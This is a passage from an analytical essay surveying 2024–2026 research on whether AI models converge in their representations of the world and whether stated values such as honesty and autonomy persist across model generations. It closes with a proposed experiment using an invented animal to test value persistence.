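Researchers have looked for shared concepts in neural networks' representations, the lists of numbers a network computes from an image or a piece of text. In 2024, four researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that different models' representations become more alike as the models become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis (Quanta Magazine, 2026) and expected models to converge on one representation of reality, whatever kind of data the models learned from.

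Part of their evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly. They then used a language model to find the ten captions most similar to the picture's own, and counted how many belonged to the same ten pictures. If three did, the score for that picture was 0.3. Average scores were higher for stronger language models.

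Later tests have mostly weakened the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that making a network deeper or wider can raise similarity scores by itself. The paper corrected for this by comparing each score with scores from shuffled data, and most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of representations disappeared. Different models still had the same items as neighbours, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

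Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, suspected that even the agreement about neighbours was an effect of small collections. With only 1,024 pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour of a car because the collection has no other car. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car at the same angle while the language model picks a caption about the same make. When they increased the collection to 15 million items, the average score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged collections. The score for images and text also stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of its size. So vision and language models seem to agree on broad categories but not on the finer distinctions within them.

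Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test on 55 language models, including recent ones. Agreement with vision models levelled off among the models that do best on reasoning tests, although the upward trend partly continued for two older measures of language ability. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) defends a form of convergence that sounds like structural realism. It compares 12 language models with 17 vision models, for a total of 204 pairs. Besides shared neighbours, it counts the links that two models share in the shortest network connecting all the items. After a correction like Gröger's, all 204 pairs agreed more than chance would explain on both measures, and agreement generally rose with the size of the models. A further test required the models to agree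 about distances too. Under a rule that cuts a shared link's score by about 63% when the two distances differ by 1%, less than 6% of the agreement remained on either measure. Any such rule lowers the score, so it is more telling that agreement also stopped rising so clearly with size.

You et al. describe this as convergence in structure but not in geometry. The parallel with Fresnel is loose, because distances are relations too, and his equations survived with their exact quantities. The networks share something more like a rough map of which things belong near each other. The study also used the same collection of 1,024 pictures, so it does not resolve the doubts Koepke et al. raised about small collections.

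Some of the agreement may come from shared training data rather than from the world, since these networks all learned from pictures and text that people made. The essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares the agreement to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved separately under similar pressures. Such similarity can be real but fragile. An image classifier may agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, yet label one a toaster with high confidence after an almost imperceptible change to the image. The essay raises the same worry about an AI's concept of goodness, which might match ours in nearly every ordinary case but differ when a powerful system pushes it to extremes.

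### Lopez-Paz on relations that hold everywhere

Developers could also try to train systems to look for lasting relations. In November 2026, David Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, used structural realism to argue for this in *Against All Likelihood*. He objects to judging a statement by the probability a language model assigns it, because the model will assign a high probability to a falsehood that appears a million times in its training text. He thinks a better sign of truth is that something stays the same when circumstances change. Citing Poincaré and Worrall on Fresnel's equations, he concludes that learning systems should look for relations and mechanisms that hold across different environments.

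His main example, which he takes from a 2019 paper he co-wrote, has three quantities. X₁ is a cause of Y, and X₂ is an effect of Y, as an infection causes a fever and the fever raises the reading on a thermometer. In each environment, a number e sets how much the quantities vary:

- X₁ is random, with mean 0 and variance e².
- Y is X₁ plus random noise with variance e².
- X₂ is Y plus random noise with variance 1.

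The task is to predict Y from a weighted sum of X₁ and X₂. The table gives the best weights in three environments, calculated from his formulas.

| Environment | Using X₁ alone | Using X₂ alone | Using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.8 for X₁, 0.2 for X₂ |
| e = 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 for X₁, 0.5 for X₂ |
| e = 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.2 for X₁, 0.8 for X₂ |

Only the rule that uses the cause alone is the same in every environment. A system that minimizes its training error will use both inputs, so its weights will depend on where it was trained. With the weights it learns at e = 1, its average squared error there is 0.5, compared with 1 for the stable rule. If e falls to 0.1, the same weights give an error of about 0.25, compared with 0.01 for the stable rule. But if e rises to 3, the stable rule does worse, with an error of 9 against 2.5. The relation that holds everywhere therefore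 doesn't give the best predictions everywhere, and Lopez-Paz accepts that a true model may have a higher training error than a false one.

With this approach, researchers can vary the environment now and see which relations hold, rather than wait for the next scientific revolution. But they have to decide which variations count, and Lopez-Paz concedes that nobody can know this in advance. Physicists before Einstein thought lengths and time intervals were the same for every observer because they had not considered the right changes of viewpoint. Stanford's complaint about hindsight therefore applies to this approach too.

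Lopez-Paz also admits there was only limited evidence that training for invariance works better than ordinary training. The problem is computationally hard, and a simple label such as "cow" carries little information about which features a system should have relied on. He hopes language models will do better because they can write out their reasoning. He proposes that a model answer a medical question as a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist might, then keep what the answers have in common. He reports no test of this, and warns that a single model's answers are not independent, so they can share errors that are common in its training data.

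Lopez-Paz suggests that the same idea could help with continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release without losing what it has already learned. The system would keep the patterns that hold across unrelated groups of users. He says the environments should not be periods of time, because the system would then reject anything new for not having held before.

The warning matters even more if someone applies the method to values, which Lopez-Paz does not do. A system that kept only the values common to every century would not include opposition to slavery. Comparing groups of living people would avoid that result, but it would preserve any prejudice that all the groups share.

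Even a perfect method for finding lasting facts would not determine what to value. De Blanc's method fits the maps without considering how much the agent values each state. If the corridor agent had wanted to avoid the right end instead of reaching it, the maps would have been the same but the translated goal would have been the opposite. A doctor and a poisoner can likewise agree on what dose of a drug is fatal. Evidence that AI models increasingly agree about the world therefore cannot show whether their values persist from one model to the next, so researchers have to measure that separately.

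## Which stated values have persisted across AI models

Whether honesty has persisted across AI models depends on whether one looks at the values models state, how they rank honesty against other values, or how they behave. When six models wrote instructions for themselves, all six regularly mentioned honesty. But when researchers made successive versions of models choose between honesty and other values, later versions gave honesty less weight in four of six model families.

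### Forced choices between values

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 language models from six families on the same ten dilemmas. Each dilemma sets two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy (letting people make their own decisions) and equity (fairness between groups). In one, a user with little savings asks for a resignation letter after a bad day at work. The model can write the letter, which counts as respecting autonomy, or first go through the user's finances and options, which counts as helpfulness.

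A model's choice can depend on the wording of a question or the order of the options. To control for wording, the researchers had Mistral Large, which was not one of the tested models, paraphrase each dilemma 20 times. Each tested model answered all 21 wordings of the ten dilemmas twice, with the options swapped the second time, giving 420 answers. A pair of answers counted only if the model chose the same value both times. A value's weight is its share of the choices that counted. Each value appears in four of the ten dilemmas, so a value that a model always chose would have a weight of about 0.4.

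The controls were necessary because two wordings put to the same model gave results almost as far apart as those from two different models. The average over all 21 wordings is much steadier, with a standard error of about 0.035. The table shows how the weights changed between the oldest and newest version tested in each family.

| Family | Versions | Safety | Helpfulness | Honesty | Autonomy | Equity |
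|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 4 | −0.09 | +0.03 | +0.02 | −0.01 | +0.04 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 6 | +0.16 | −0.03 | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Gemini (Google) | 4 | +0.13 | −0.03 | −0.06 | −0.13 | +0.09 |
| Llama (Meta) | 4 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.09 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Grok (xAI) | 2 | −0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | +0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 | −0.09 | +0.08 |

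The weight given to autonomy fell in five model families, while equity gained weight in five and safety in four. Claude's drop in autonomy, one of the five, is too small to distinguish from no change. The weights must add up to one, so autonomy's can fall just because a newer model gives safety more weight.

Five falls out of six would be weak evidence alone, because if each family were equally likely to go up or down, at least five would move in the same direction about 22% of the time. Mitic and colleagues therefore used all 22 versions. They scored how closely a value's weight followed the order of release within each family, from +1 for a steady rise to −1 for a steady fall, then combined the scores, giving more weight to families with more versions. They then shuffled the order of the versions within each family 200,000 times, recalculating the combined score each time. Only 1.3% of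 the shuffles produced an overall trend as strong as the real one.

The trends in autonomy and equity remained significant after a correction for testing five values at once, but those in safety, honesty and helpfulness did not. The overall result also depends on how the model families are weighted. If all six count equally, shuffled orders match the real trend 18% of the time. Mitic and colleagues reply that two versions cannot show a trend, so Grok and DeepSeek, which have two each, should count for less than GPT, which has six. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for a shared trend comes mostly from four families.

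### Was the loss of autonomy just caution?

A model that refuses dangerous requests more often will score lower on autonomy, and its developer may well want that. To check for this, Mitic and colleagues divided the four autonomy dilemmas by their stakes. They classed a drone design that someone could misuse and a cancer patient's plan to stop chemotherapy as high-stakes. They classed the resignation letter and a satirical sketch about men at work as low-stakes, although resigning might be high-stakes for someone with no savings.

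The share of choices that favoured autonomy fell by 22 percentage points on average in the low-stakes dilemmas, but by less than one in the high-stakes ones. The researchers conclude that the decline happened where safety was not at issue.

But large changes in individual models cancel out in the high-stakes average. Gemini's share fell from 35% to zero and GPT's from 17% to zero, while Grok's rose from zero to 41%. Without Grok, the average falls by 9 points. DeepSeek, which fell from 67% to 3%, accounts for nearly half of the low-stakes decline. Each percentage comes from about 40 pairs of answers to only two dilemmas. Autonomy does seem to have declined in harmless cases, but not only in those.

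The researchers also gave the dilemmas to 1,649 people in the United States, who favoured autonomy 54% of the time when the stakes were low and 46% when they were high. The newest GPT, Gemini and Llama models tested never chose autonomy in either case. Older versions of all three had treated some of these cases differently, though not always in the same direction as people did.

### Instructions that models write for themselves

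A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model reads before a conversation. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models an empty system prompt and tools for rewriting it. A model would draft a version, test it in conversations, and then adopt it or declare that it had finished. Each model did three runs with the task of improving itself, three with the task of making itself happier, and three with no assigned goal, for a total of 54 runs. Stroganov usually limited runs to 20 versions but let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

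Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of the nine runs of every model. Helpfulness fell just short because GPT-4o expressed it in only four. The three shared values were present from the first version, but their wording kept changing. In its improvement runs, GPT-4o typically replaced about 30% of the distinct words each time, often with near-synonyms such as "Dynamic" for "Adaptive". Claude Sonnet 4.5 once cut a 269-word prompt to eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

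This looks like structure outlasting vocabulary, but the result depends on a judgment about which words express the same value. GPT-4o rarely wrote "honest" or "truth", so its honesty score includes words such as "accurate" and "transparent". Accuracy doesn't require honesty, so a stricter reader might not count honesty as shared by all six models. The values also look less stable in a simpler word count. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model dropped all its vocabulary for at least one of four values (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) between one version and the next.

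The study measures the wording of prompts, which can change a great deal without much effect on behaviour. Stroganov took 20 of GPT-4o's revisions and had the model answer a test question under the old prompt and under the new one. GPT-4o then judged the two answers without knowing which was which, once in each order. Its preference changed with the order in all 20 cases, so it could not reliably tell the answers apart. If a hundred rewrites made so little difference, the fact that a word survived them all is weak evidence about what the model will do.

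Each model's underlying network also stayed the same throughout. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any system prompt, and each one's finished prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, most likely because the same network kept writing down the same values. The study therefore shows how consistent each model is with itself, not what a later model inherits. The six models also didn't arrive at honesty independently, since they come from four companies that train assistants for similar purposes and on much of the same public text.

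### Survey answers and the stages of training

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey participants in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They sent each model 150,000 queries and scored the answers on ten values from a standard psychological theory, including power, tradition, benevolence and stimulation (a taste for novelty and excitement). Successive releases of GPT, Qwen and Llama had different value profiles, so later training had changed the models' values.

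The researchers also report that each family's answers became more concentrated from one generation to the next. This is clearest when they compare recent models with much older ones, such as GPT-2 from 2019. But in their figures for later GPT models, the spread of answers increased from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5.

Stimulation did persist in the GPT family, ranking first in all six models listed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. It is hard to say what valuing excitement would mean for a chatbot. Training may have favoured upbeat answers, or questions written for people may measure something else in a model.

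Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, studied when a model acquires such leanings. They put four fairly small Llama and Qwen models through the two stages that usually follow a model's initial, general training on text. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference training, it learns to favour the better of two answers. At intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

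Most of the change came early in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning one Llama model on real conversations with a chatbot raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and that share was close to its peak after about a tenth of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on artificial instructions raised neutral answers by only one point and supportive answers by 15. Both datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions about immigration.

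Preference training usually changed stated values less, because the better and worse answers in the common datasets tend to take the same position and differ in style. But one method raised support on climate change by 27 points.

The researchers then had another language model write pairs of answers that took opposite positions. Training on these pairs with a method called DPO raised one model's support for immigration by 53 points, while training with another method, PPO, hardly changed it. PPO includes a penalty for departing from the earlier model, and weakening it allowed larger changes. Under PPO, the values persisted because the training method discouraged change, much as old equations survive partly because physicists reject theories that do not reproduce them.

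If larger models behave in the same way, a value will reappear in the next generation when the developer reuses the examples that taught it. Its persistence then reflects the developer's choice to keep it, which may be a good choice, but the persistence isn't evidence of that.

### When one model trains the next

In a few experiments, one model directly shapes another. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a trait through ten generations of models, each learning from text that the previous one produced. The models' behaviour retained about 86% of the trait's strength at each step from the first generation to the fifth, and about 93% at each step after that, so the tenth generation shows the trait about 38% as strongly as the first. A measurement of the networks' internal activity fell much more slowly, to about 77%, so a later model may carry a trace of a trait that it seldom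 expresses. The researchers partly selected the chains they followed, so the figures may not apply to a typical chain.

How a model inherits from its predecessor also matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) compares models that start from their predecessor's network with models that start afresh and learn from its text and some new data. When the facts stayed the same, models that inherited the network gained knowledge with each generation. When the facts changed, their accuracy fell about four times as fast as that of the models that started afresh, and they gave two to four times as many outdated answers. They still did better overall, but their lead shrank from 0.46 to 0.17. The experiment tested only facts, but if values behave the same way, inheriting a network would preserve both good values and outdated conclusions.

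In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a small parent model writes a specification for a child and then trains it. With the most training text tested, 11 of 16 further offspring had exact copies of the specification, but a child recovered only about 36% of the parent's advantage over guessing on seven tests of ability. A specification can therefore be copied exactly even when much of the parent's ability is lost. The experiment did not measure values, but it gives a reason not to assume that a successor that can repeat a list of values will act on them.

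*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) examines whether five models would choose to set up a successor as a continuation of themselves, as a subordinate, or as a system that follows its operator. Their choices may show whether a model would try to pass on its own preferences, but not whether a successor would keep them.

### What a developer says it may revise

Outside such experiments, people decide what each new model should value, and some developers publish their intentions. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It states that it is the "final authority" on that vision and that a model's behaviour may fall short of the vision.

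In a passage of Claude's constitution quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic says it expects to make important changes and that parts of its current thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect". The passage does not distinguish values that later versions must keep from values they may drop, and thezvi points out that it also does not specify who has to approve a change.

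Existing models have some part in which values persist. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) list "several Claude models" among the constitution's authors, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic asked earlier versions of Claude for input. During training, a model also uses the constitution to criticize and revise its own answers. A value could last because people at Anthropic keep it in the text, because earlier models' feedback favors it, or because training on the text reproduces it. Comparing successive Claude models does not distinguish between these explanations.

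Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles, whereas the 2026 version explains the reasons for them. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to understand why the company wants them to behave in certain ways, so that they can apply broad principles in new situations. A model that has learned the reason for a rule could in principle notice when the rule no longer serves that reason, but whether models do this would have to be tested by experiment.

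### The missing experiment

None of these studies shows a model giving up a conclusion for good reasons while keeping the value behind it. Mitic and colleagues recorded changes in what models choose, but not the reasons for them. Stroganov's study included no new evidence that could have made a conclusion wrong. The suggested design below borrows from several of the studies.

Suppose researchers invent an animal, the marl, so that it appears in no model's earlier training data. They train one model to prioritize sparing animals pain and another to prioritize saving keepers money. Both models learn that marls feel nothing in cold water and that cold water is cheaper than warm. Both will advise keepers to use cold water, but for different reasons.

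Next, the researchers train a successor to each model and include in the training data reports of careful experiments showing that cold water hurts marls. They do not teach either value again, because a value might then survive only because it was retaught. The first successor should now recommend warm water, while the second should still recommend cold because the evidence has no bearing on cost.

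The researchers also ask about something that was in neither model's training, such as a cheap travelling crate that bruises the animals, because a successor that changes its advice about water might only have learned a new rule. The table shows how they could interpret the first successor's answers.

| Advice about water | Advice about the crate | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Avoid it | It gave up the conclusion and kept the value |
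| Warm | Use it | It learned a new rule about water and lost the value |
| Cold | Avoid it | It kept the value but did not apply the new evidence |
| Cold | Use it | It kept the old advice without the reason for it |

Some successors should read only confident, unsupported claims that cold water is cruel. If they change their advice as readily as the first group did, the first group was probably responding to repetition rather than good reasons. Others should read equally careful reports about something irrelevant, such as the colour of marls, which should not change their advice.

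The researchers would need to word each question in many ways, as Mitic and colleagues did, test many pairs of models, and report every result. Half of the successors could start from their predecessor's network and half could be trained from scratch. The models should also have to act, for example by ordering equipment on a fixed budget, since a model may recommend warm water and then buy the cheaper tank. The researchers should write down beforehand which answers would count as keeping the value, so that they cannot decide afterwards that whatever survived was the essential part.
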